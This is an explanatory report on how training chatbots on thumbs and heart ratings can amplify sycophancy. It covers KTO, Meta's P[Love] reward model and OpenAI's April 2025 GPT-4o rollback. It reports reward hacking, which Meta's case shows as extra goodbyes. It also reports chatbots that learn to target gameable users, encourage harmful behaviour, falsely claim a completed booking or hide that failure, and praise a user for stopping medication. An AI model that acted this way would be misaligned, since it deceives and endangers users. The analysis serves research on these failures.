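$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\right]$$

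$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{after a thumbs-up}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{after a thumbs-down}\end{cases}$$

The other terms are:

- $\sigma$, the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 for zero;
- $z_0$, the reference point, which is the average of $r_\theta$ over the model's own answers and so measures how far the model has moved overall;
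- $\beta$, which sets how quickly the benefit of a further change levels off (a larger value keeps the model closer to the frozen copy);
- $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, the weights on liked and disliked answers, with $\lambda_y$ standing for whichever applies.

Suppose the training data include the woman's thumbs-down on the correction about the Great Wall. At the start, the model is identical to its copy, so $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both zero. With a weight of 1, the loss on this example is 0.5. If the correction is 100 tokens long and training makes each token 10% less likely, $r_\theta$ falls to about −10.5. With $\beta$ at the usual 0.1 and $z_0$ still near zero, the loss drops to 0.26, and the calculation would be the same whatever the correction said about the Moon.

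The reference point $z_0$ discourages changes that apply to every answer. If the model only began every answer more cheerfully, $z_0$ would rise along with $r_\theta$ and the loss would barely improve. To reduce the loss further, the model has to learn what distinguishes the liked answers from the others. On a factual question, that could be accuracy, a clear explanation, or agreement with the belief in the user's message.

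KTO partly resists stray ratings. The logistic curve is flat at both ends, so the method nearly ignores an answer whose probability has already changed a lot. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a liked answer that training has made much less likely may be mislabelled, but they warn that KTO can also ignore difficult examples the model needs. They also show that when people disagree about two answers to the same prompt, KTO with equal weights moves the model towards the majority's choice. This helps when most raters know the fact, but not when most of the people who word a question in a particular way share a misconception.

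The weights matter because thumbs data are lopsided. In Chatterji and colleagues' sample of rated ChatGPT answers, 86% of ratings were thumbs-up. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that the liked answers together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the disliked ones. In that sample, each thumbs-down would then get four to six times the weight of a thumbs-up, so a user who marks down a true correction would have more influence than one who approves of it.

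Training on one-bit labels doesn't have to damage accuracy. In one test in the KTO paper, training with KTO raised a model's score from 39.0% to 53.5% on a set of math problems and from 57.2% to 58.6% on a broad knowledge test. But the researchers made those labels from a dataset of compared answers, marking the preferred answer in each comparison as good and the other as bad, and thumbs ratings from a live product may reward different things.

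### Meta's model of what people love

Han and colleagues used the other method at Meta. They called their reward model P[Love] because it estimates the probability that a message will get a heart.

They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. They also wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to train on and easy to read as positive or negative, but accuracy was not one of their criteria.

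The training set held one million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation. Examples with a heart made up 10% of the set, about a hundred times their share in the live product, to give the model enough of them to learn from. Given one loved and one unloved message at random, P[Love] scored the loved one higher 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how many hearts those versions received.

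Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons. They took a public dataset of compared answers, randomly discarded one answer from each pair and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting people's preferences than one trained on the full pairs. Live ratings are harder to learn from because a generous rater or a pleasant topic can raise them, which couldn't happen here because the labels came from comparisons.

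The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used a weight of 0.7 for a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 for a safety reward model, both built from paid raters' judgements. They differed only in the weight on P[Love]. During training, the model wrote four candidate answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
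|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues put the loss in helpfulness at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, and thought the moderate version was the better tradeoff. The gains in hearts look smaller as counts. The aggressive version got about 1,280 hearts per million messages, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. The moderate version's gain could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 19%.

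The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through a surface feature that happened to correlate with high ratings. Users had often left hearts as they signed off, so the model began to say goodbye more often, sometimes in every turn of an ongoing conversation. Both retrained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. However, the goodbyes can't explain much of the gain. If a message with "bye" is twice as likely as average to get a heart, the extra goodbyes in the aggressive version would add only about two of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone, since the gain was largest in role play, relationship support and casual chat.

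The published measurements of the three versions cover helpfulness, safety violations, needless refusals, the P[Love] score and hearts from live users, but not factual accuracy. The fall in helpfulness may include some loss of accuracy, because the raters judged general conversation and reasoning, but a single average can't show how much.

Han and colleagues noticed that P[Love] seemed poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, but they gave no figure for this. They concluded that it was probably useful only for tone or style, and recommended separate factuality checks before a release. A reward model that scores true and false answers equally won't by itself push a chatbot towards falsehood. But the scores can be equal on average even if the model scores true answers higher for some users and answers that confirm the user's beliefs higher for others.

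P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely like being refused. Filtering the training data made only a marginal difference, so Meta's team relied on the safety reward to compensate. P[Love] might also give low scores to corrections, which can be just as unwelcome as refusals, and Meta's training had no separate reward for factual accuracy to offset this.

### How training magnifies a small preference

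Reinforcement learning usually includes a brake. Without one, a chat model can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, often called the base policy. Training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old one's. The best possible solution has a simple form:

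$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose 10% of the base model's answers confirm the myth that astronauts can see the Great Wall, and the other 90% correct it. If the reward model scores a confirming answer 0.2 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the probability of confirming answers relative to corrections grows by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. Their share becomes 0.74/(0.74 + 0.90), or 45%.

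The starting share and the strength of the brake both make a large difference. With the same gap of 0.2, the shares after training would be:

| Confirming answers before training | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

If the base model never repeats a myth, the myth's probability stays at zero, because the formula only multiplies the base model's probabilities. Accurate base models therefore have some protection against this effect, but a model that already wavers when the user states a belief has much less. The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real training runs often stop well short of it.

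The effect of training can differ sharply between two wordings of the same question. In the earlier invented example, users who asked neutrally approved of the true answer 18 percentage points more often than the false one, while users who opened with "I've always read that..." approved of the false one 24 points more often. If predicted approval is the reward, $\beta$ stays at 0.1, and the base model confirms the myth 10% of the time with either wording, training lowers that rate to about 2% for the neutral question and raises it to 55% for the leading one.

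In that example, one user in seven asked the leading question, so the overall share of confirming answers would fall only slightly, from 10% to about 9%. A developer that tested only neutral questions would even conclude that training on ratings had made its model more accurate.

### Approval as one reward among several

Developers rarely train on user approval alone. They can add it to existing rewards, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, and approval may then seem too minor to outweigh the other rewards.

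Suppose a primary reward scores the correction about the Wall 0.3 higher than the confirming answer, while a reward based on ratings scores the confirming answer 0.5 higher. The developer gives the primary reward a weight of 0.6 and the ratings a weight of 0.4. The difference between the totals is

$$0.4\times0.5-0.6\times0.3=0.20-0.18=0.02$$

in favour of the confirming answer. The primary reward has the larger weight and prefers the truth, yet it loses, because the ratings separate the two answers more widely.

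With $\beta$ at 0.1, a net gap of 0.02 would raise confirming answers only from 10% to about 12%. The primary reward alone, at the same weight, would have cut them to about 2%. Most of the damage in this example is therefore the loss of an improvement that training would otherwise have made. Comparing the model before and after training would show almost none of that loss. To measure it, the developer would have to train a second version without the ratings, as Meta did with its baseline.

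The weight of a reward doesn't show its influence by itself, because a weight of 0.1 on scores that vary a great deal can count for more than a weight of 0.6 on scores that hardly vary. Meta's team paired each reward model with its own set of prompts, so scores from different reward models weren't weighed against each other on the same answer. All the rewards still trained the same model, and helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose.

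### When optimisation favours agreement

These examples give every confirming answer the same score and every correction the same score, but real scores vary within each group. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition. Let $p$ be the share of the base model's answers that agree with a user's false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those answers, and $m_0$ the same average over the rest. Full training changes the share of agreeing answers by

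$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore grows exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the base model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, so a model that answers from its knowledge regardless of the user's view is hard to train into agreeing with users this way.

When the brake is strong, agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. When it is weak, a few answers with exceptionally high scores can determine whether agreement grows. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.3 and the tenth, which is particularly charming, scores 0.9. Agreeing answers then average only 0.36. With a strong brake ($\beta$ at 1), training lowers their share from 10% to 9%. With a weak one ($\beta$ at 0.1), it raises their share to 38%, nearly all of it charming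 answers. A developer that tried light training first, with the strong brake, would therefore have seen agreement fall.

Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward scores to raters' preferences. In their model, raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, and a reward model learns from many such pairs. Which answer it favours depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, so one lopsided comparison can outweigh several close ones. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the reward model will favour correction overall. A blatant falsehood that nearly everyone rejects can therefore offset many mild preferences for agreement, if the data include such comparisons.

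The researchers also tested how often real reward models score agreeing answers higher. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an objection, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to a chat model's answers. As the number of candidates grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreeing answers higher and fell on the others.

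On most prompts, the reward models scored true answers higher. That matches the earlier finding that paid raters mostly chose true answers over persuasive false ones. But these reward models weren't trained on thumbs ratings from a chat product. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that the lean towards agreement will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as in a chat product.

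Their proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the notation used here, the penalty for a given prompt is

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

For the myth that rose from 10% to 45%, the penalty is 0.2, equal to the advantage the reward model had given it, so the share returns to 10%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of stopping agreement from rising. Since calculating a penalty for every prompt would be impractical, they also give a version with a single penalty for all prompts.

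The penalty only stops training from making a model confirm false beliefs more often, so a model that confirmed a myth 10% of the time before training may continue to do so. The developer must also detect agreement, which people often convey through framing or emphasis, and know which beliefs are false. It may not know this for the obscure questions where ratings are most misleading. Penalizing all agreement would remove the need to know, but it would also penalize the chatbot for agreeing with a medievalist who is right. The researchers derived the penalty mathematically and left a practical test for later work.

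### Simulated users

Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained a chatbot, built on Llama 3, on ratings from users simulated by language models. In each round, the latest version talked to the simulated users, and the researchers then used KTO to train it on the ratings. The chatbot had already had safety training and behaved well in most of the settings at the start.

One setting used 12,800 opening questions about politics that let the chatbot infer the user's opinion. The chatbot tended to agree with users even before the training, and afterwards it agreed strongly, however extreme their views. Every simulated user in this setting was what the researchers call gameable, meaning that improper tactics could win a positive rating. The result shows how readily a model learns to exploit such users, but not how many real people are like them. Political opinions are also, again, only a rough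 substitute for factual claims.

In simulated therapy conversations where as few as 2% of the users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour only with those users. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent, but the researchers found that the chatbot could identify them without those hints. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the group got smaller.

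Ordinary tests would probably have missed this. Even when all the users were gameable, training often left the chatbot's scores unchanged on two sycophancy tests from the 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues. When 2% of users were gameable in the therapy setting, the scores were no different from the original model's. A developer could therefore run a standard check for agreement with false suggestions, find nothing, and release a chatbot that agrees with the few users who reward agreement.

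Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by having GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, regardless of their rating. This often helped, but none of the four kinds of filter they tried was clearly the best. In the setting where the chatbot couldn't complete a booking, filtering stopped it from falsely claiming success, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter had removed the lies it could detect, but the chatbot was still rewarded for hiding the failure. Similarly, if a filter for factual answers caught only outright false statements, a chatbot might learn to say that opinions differ.

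Mixing in conventional safety data worked less well. In the therapy setting, it made little difference even when it was up to 75% of the training data, although it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, not real ones. They say that repeatedly deploying the chatbot to collect real ratings would have been very expensive and, in settings like these, ethically doubtful. They cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual and programming questions. They expect users to be easier to manipulate than annotators because users reveal more about themselves. They also say that their conclusions hold even if only a small minority of users behave like the simulated ones.

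The last reply defends the result on targeting well, because few people would deny that 2% of users might reward a chatbot for the wrong things. It doesn't show how fast targeting would emerge in a real product. Every simulated conversation produced a rating, but at Meta only about one message in a thousand does. Of 100,000 real ratings, 2% is 2,000, which may be enough to teach a model a broad habit such as agreeing with anxious users, but is far too few to teach it which of thousands of separate misconceptions to confirm.

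### Changes in tone and changes in fact

Training on heart reactions seems to have changed the style of Meta's chatbot more than anything else. The retrained versions used more exclamation marks and a more cheerful tone, but their responses were almost the same length. If training on approval changed only style, it might have little effect on factual answers, but there are two reasons to doubt that its effects are so limited.

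Training on user votes can change what a model states as fact, not only its style. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) found that the votes of one or a few ordinary users can implant false facts that the retrained model then repeats to everyone, whether the developer uses KTO or DPO. These users would be acting deliberately, and the main tests used small models, so the finding doesn't measure the harm done by honest mistakes.

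A change in tone can itself reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations rewritten more warmly, with instructions to keep the content the same. They trained five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies, then compared them with the original models on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

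The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the originals, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Sadness widened it the most.

In that comparison, the warm models' error rate was about 6.8 points higher than the originals' on plain questions, where the user stated no belief. So only about four of the 11 points are specific to users who are mistaken. The rest looks like a general loss of reliability, which a developer could find by running ordinary factual tests after changing the tone.

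The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) gives examples of both effects. A user said he thought Hitler had escaped to Argentina and asked whether this was true. The original model answered no and explained that Hitler had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model invited the user to explore an intriguing piece of history, and added that many people believed in the escape and that declassified documents supported it. Another user, who stated no belief, asked whether the Moon landings were real. The original model answered yes, while the warm one answered that opinions differed.

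Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on the knowledge test, so they hadn't become less capable overall. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, produced similar but smaller and less consistent losses.

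No user rated anything in this study, and the warm models learned by imitation. Its findings apply to thumbs ratings only if training on approval makes a chatbot warmer, as it did at Meta, and a warmer chatbot makes more factual errors, as it did in Oxford. These results come from different models and different kinds of training, and Meta's extra cheerfulness may have been milder than the warmth the Oxford team trained into its models. Meta could test the connection directly by asking its three versions the same factual questions, with and without a false belief attached.

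## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of a company training a chat product on thumbs ratings. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI. Meta trained one version of its chatbot without the reward for hearts to see what that reward changed, but OpenAI has published no such comparison for its update. Most of what outsiders know about the update comes from OpenAI's two posts, of April 29 and May 2, and from a later newspaper investigation.

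### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. In the April 25 release notes, it told users that GPT-4o would be better at choosing when to save memories and at solving science and maths problems, and would be "more proactive" in conversation. OpenAI didn't mention thumbs ratings in the notes.

Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. OpenAI says this quickly mitigated much of the problem. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The update was in use for about three days as launched and for another day or two with the new system prompt.

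One user told ChatGPT about a version of the trolley problem in which they saved a toaster and let some cows and cats die. CNN (2025) reported that ChatGPT called this "not 'wrong'" and said it only showed what the user valued. Another user said they had stopped taking their medication. In the BBC report *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken quotes ChatGPT's reply: "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on that case.

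People posted these replies because they were startling, and a screenshot can leave out earlier messages that prompted the answer. The examples show that the model could respond like this, but not how often it did. OpenAI's admission that the update was "overly flattering or agreeable" is better evidence, since the company could look at far more conversations than any reporter.

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in the rollback was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation for *The New York Times*, reports that these included the restored version, released in late March. Staff called that version GG and the April version HH. OpenAI went back no further than GG because it didn't want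 to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

### What OpenAI blamed

The second post lists several changes in the update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" in making the model sycophantic once they were combined. It gave the example of the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had "likely" amplified the shift.

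In OpenAI's account, the thumbs signal was one of several contributors, and something else may have started the shift it amplified. The primary signal could have lost influence even if nobody reduced its weight, because a second reward can reverse its ranking of two answers by scoring them further apart. OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal measured or how much weight either signal had.

OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory feature, which lets the chatbot draw on a user's earlier conversations, make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

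Neither post reports an experiment that isolates the thumbs signal. Testing every combination of just three changes would require eight versions of the model, and the update contained more than three changes. OpenAI normally tests adjustments separately before combining them, so it may well have had a version with only the thumbs signal added. It says each change looked beneficial individually, but its launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so a change could have looked beneficial and still made the model more sycophantic.

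Even with a full set of versions, there might be no single figure for how much of the flattery was due to the thumbs signal. In an invented example, the old model flatters in 10% of its answers. Adding the thumbs signal alone raises this to 12%, adding memory alone raises it to 13%, and adding both raises it to 30%. The thumbs signal then accounts for 2 percentage points if measured by adding it to the old model, but 17 if measured by removing it from the finished update. If OpenAI is right that the changes caused harm in combination, the second figure would be more useful for deciding whether to keep the signal.

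The system prompt may also have contributed. VentureBeat (2025) reports that on the Monday, OpenAI's model designer Aidan McLaughlin announced a first fix and said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. OpenAI's second post doesn't list this as a cause. A badly worded prompt could have produced some of the weekend's flattery even if user ratings had no effect. The new instructions in the Sunday fix worked, but that doesn't show that the original prompt was at fault, because instructions can also suppress a habit that a model learned in training.

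Hill and Valentino-DeVries are much more definite about the cause. They and their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They write that the company's teams examined what went into HH and found that "the culprit" was training that had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. This is good evidence that people inside the company came to blame user approval. But the article doesn't explain how the teams reached that conclusion or why the changes to memory and data were no longer considered causes.

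The restored version complicates this explanation. If OpenAI first used thumbs as a reward in April, they can't have made GG sycophantic in March.

### Whether the signal was new

OpenAI's two posts differ on whether training on thumbs ratings was new. In the first, OpenAI describes the ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models to apply its published principles, and says the mistake was to focus "too much on short-term feedback". In the second, OpenAI says the update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on thumbs ratings. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows the industry closely, took this to mean that OpenAI had never used the ratings to influence a model in this way, which surprised him because the company had been collecting them for years.

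User feedback had reached OpenAI's models by other routes, including flagged answers used to improve GPT-4. In August 2024, OpenAI announced a GPT-4o update that its experiments showed users "tend to prefer", and said it was trying new research methods based partly on user feedback. The two posts are compatible if ratings had previously helped staff choose training data or select between versions and became a direct reward only in April 2025, or if OpenAI already had one reward based on thumbs ratings and added another. The first explanation fits the wording of the second post better, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed either.

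If the thumbs-based reward was new, the difference between GG and HH at least includes the effect of introducing it. If OpenAI only gave an existing reward more weight, GG already contained some of that effect, and comparing the two versions would understate the effect of training on thumbs ratings.

### Why the tests passed the update

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidates for the update, each with a slightly different recipe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the engineers narrowed these down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those with some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one candidate, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

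That test counted thumbs ratings, so it shared a weakness with the training. In the earlier Great Wall example, a chatbot that agreed with every user got nine points more approval than one that always told the truth. Switching to the agreeable chatbot would count as an improvement in an A/B test, even though every user with the misconception would then get a false answer.

The test also measured side-by-side choices and patterns of use. These add information, but they come from the same population, and people who like being agreed with may choose agreeable answers and return for more. At Meta, new users who left more hearts on their first day were more likely to stay. Whether users return each day is therefore a poor safeguard against a model that has learned to please them, though OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to tell how much pleasing users contributed to HH's success.

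The warning came from OpenAI employees. Before a launch, experienced staff talk to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too inclined to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

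OpenAI describes the warning more vaguely. It says that some testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off", but that none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and some were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI does say that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

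The company then had to choose between good test results and what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers. It launched HH because the users who tried it had responded well, and a week later it called this the wrong decision. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers. The testers' impressions deserved more weight than a few employees' opinions would normally have against the preferences of a much larger group of users. They were the only check in OpenAI's account that had picked up the problem and didn't depend on users' approval.

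Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems but hadn't made that research part of its launch process. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts this with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement" and concludes that the company released the update prematurely. Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have had sycophancy tests, but he questions what they would have shown. His doubt is reasonable, since standard sycophancy tests often showed no change in the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings.

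A fall in factual accuracy might not have stopped the launch either. OpenAI says it had used its tests for hallucination (invented or false statements) and deception "more to track overall progress" than to block a release. Its other tests covered areas such as maths, coding and general usefulness. A model can do well on all of these and still agree with a user who states a false belief, because an ordinary maths problem doesn't include a wrong answer that the user wants to hear.

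The test users had liked HH, but complaints began as soon as everyone had it. People may enjoy praise for a day and then tire of it, which is consistent with OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. Or the complaints may have come from a vocal minority while most users remained content. The posts don't include HH's approval rate over the weekend, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its ratings ever fell.

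Later events suggest that opinion was at least divided. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport. Altman soon announced that paying users would get GPT-4o back. However, these users wanted the version of GPT-4o that followed the rollback, and even they may have found HH too validating.

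### What the update shows about facts

OpenAI's posts describe flattery, validated doubts and encouragement of impulsive acts, but they include no measurement of factual error. Most of the replies that became famous are of the same kind. Praising someone for stopping medication endorses a decision, and preferring a toaster to a cow is a question of values. HH also told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential", which is a forecast, though an implausible one.

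A few reports come closer to matters of fact. Fortune describes a user who claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet" and received enthusiastic encouragement. Thacker (2025), in *Introducing the Glazing Score*, mentions people whose IQ, which can be measured, ChatGPT had exaggerated. But these claims were about the users themselves, who had a strong personal interest in them. They are little evidence of how HH would have answered someone who asked whether astronauts can see the Great Wall.

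*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* defines factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim that the model would otherwise recognise as false, because the user appears to support it. A single screenshot can't establish this, since it doesn't show what the model would have said if the user had kept quiet. A test has to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user backing a wrong answer. To find out whether the update made things worse, a researcher would do this with both versions. If $h$ is HH's error rate and $g$ is GG's, the change in factual sycophancy is

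$$(h_{\text{belief}}-h_{\text{neutral}})-(g_{\text{belief}}-g_{\text{neutral}})$$

Suppose GG gets 12% of questions wrong when they are asked neutrally and 24% when the user suggests a wrong answer, while HH gets 10% and 30% wrong. HH is more accurate on neutral questions, as OpenAI's claims about science and maths would suggest. But a user's false belief adds 20 points to HH's error rate, compared with 12 for GG, so factual sycophancy has risen by eight points. No outside group appears to have published a test that would supply real figures.

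Outsiders had little opportunity to compare the March and April versions. OpenAI had made the March version available through its API, the programming interface that researchers use to put thousands of questions to a model. The April version was available only in ChatGPT at launch, and OpenAI published no benchmark results with it, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). Anyone who started testing it on the Monday would have been using a changed system prompt. OpenAI could still compare the two versions if it has kept both.

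The closest published test on factual questions used an earlier GPT-4o. *SycEval*, by Bikia, Daneshjou and Koyejo, challenged three models' answers to questions on maths and medicine. ChatGPT-4o changed its answer in 56.71% of cases, but this figure includes accepting valid corrections. Across the three models, 43.52% of cases ended with a change to a right answer and 14.66% with a change to a wrong one, so about three quarters of what the study counts as sycophancy made the answers more accurate. Because GPT-4o already changed its answers when challenged before the April update, attributing this behaviour to the update would require comparing the updated model's score with the earlier version's.

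The backlash led other people to write tests, but most measure several things at once. One of Thacker's questions begins "I heard that plants grow better when you talk to them" and asks whether tone matters. A good answer would question the premise, so the question nearly tests factual agreement, although the premise is doubtful rather than plainly false. The rest of his test covers paranoia, moral panic and codependent thinking, so a single score for the whole test can't show how a model handles facts.

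A model that flatters users more may not confirm more of their false beliefs. *Syco-bench* has four parts, which measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position to match the user's, favours ideas because they are the user's, and plays along with delusions. Across the models tested, scores on one part were only weakly related to scores on another, so either these are largely separate habits or some of the parts measure sycophancy badly. Rankings can also reverse between tests. Gemini was the most sycophantic of the three models in *SycEval* but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, a test of social behaviour such as excessive validation that VentureBeat presented as a response to the GPT-4o backlash.

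The Oxford experiments are evidence of the opposite. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained GPT-4o and four other models to sound warmer, the models made more factual errors. HH was a more effusive version of the same model as GG, so it probably confirmed more false beliefs than GG did. But OpenAI used a different training method and worked on the model's problem-solving at the same time, so the effect could be anywhere from trivial to serious.

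Clearer examples of ChatGPT confirming something false come from a longer period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, a claim a mathematician could have checked. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, and describe the chatbot as a yes-man for some users throughout the spring and summer of 2025. HH was in use for only a few days of that time, and for much of the rest the default was GG, the version OpenAI had restored.

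## Ways to use ratings without rewarding users' errors

OpenAI withdrew the April update but kept its thumbs buttons. Users notice faults that testers miss, but it is hard to use their knowledge without also rewarding answers that match their mistaken beliefs. The proposed remedies differ mainly in who or what decides whether a claim is true.

### Checking the answers that users reject

A developer can treat a thumbs-down as a request for a fact-check. A person or a fact-checking model looks up the claims in the answer, and the reward is based on the result instead of the user's rating. For example, if a woman gave a thumbs-down to an answer that corrected her belief that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall, the checker would find that the answer was right, and training would make the correction more likely.

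Thumbs-down ratings are a poor way to find false answers when most of the users giving them are mistaken. In the earlier invented example, 90% of the users who began with "I've always read that..." held the misconception. Suppose they rate 1,000 answers, of which 900 correct the misconception and 100 confirm it. If they approve of 80% of the answers that match their belief and 50% of the others, 423 corrections and 23 confirmations get a thumbs-down. The checker would review those 446 answers to find 23 false ones, and would miss the other 77 because they got a thumbs-up. Checking 446 answers at random would find about 45 false ones.

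In the example, only 20% of users who ask the neutral question hold the misconception, and their rejections pick out false answers better than chance. About 16% of the answers they reject are false, compared with 10% of all answers. A developer therefore has to check some liked and unrated answers as well.

Language models can make fact-checking affordable. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using a model with web access to look for factual errors in answers to prompts that represented ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Human checkers agreed with the model on 75% of claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

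Even a good checker can do harm if nearly all the answers it checks are true. If it wrongly failed 5% of the true answers in the example, it would fail 21 of the 423 corrections, almost as many as the 23 real errors in the set. A second check would correctly pass many of those 21, unless both checkers relied on the same mistaken web page.

### Scoring facts and tone separately

Han and colleagues thought their model for predicting heart reactions was probably useful only for tone or style, but during training it scored whole messages, including any facts in them. To use ratings only for tone, a developer could have the chat model write several versions of an answer, group the versions that make the same claims, and compare predicted approval only within each group.

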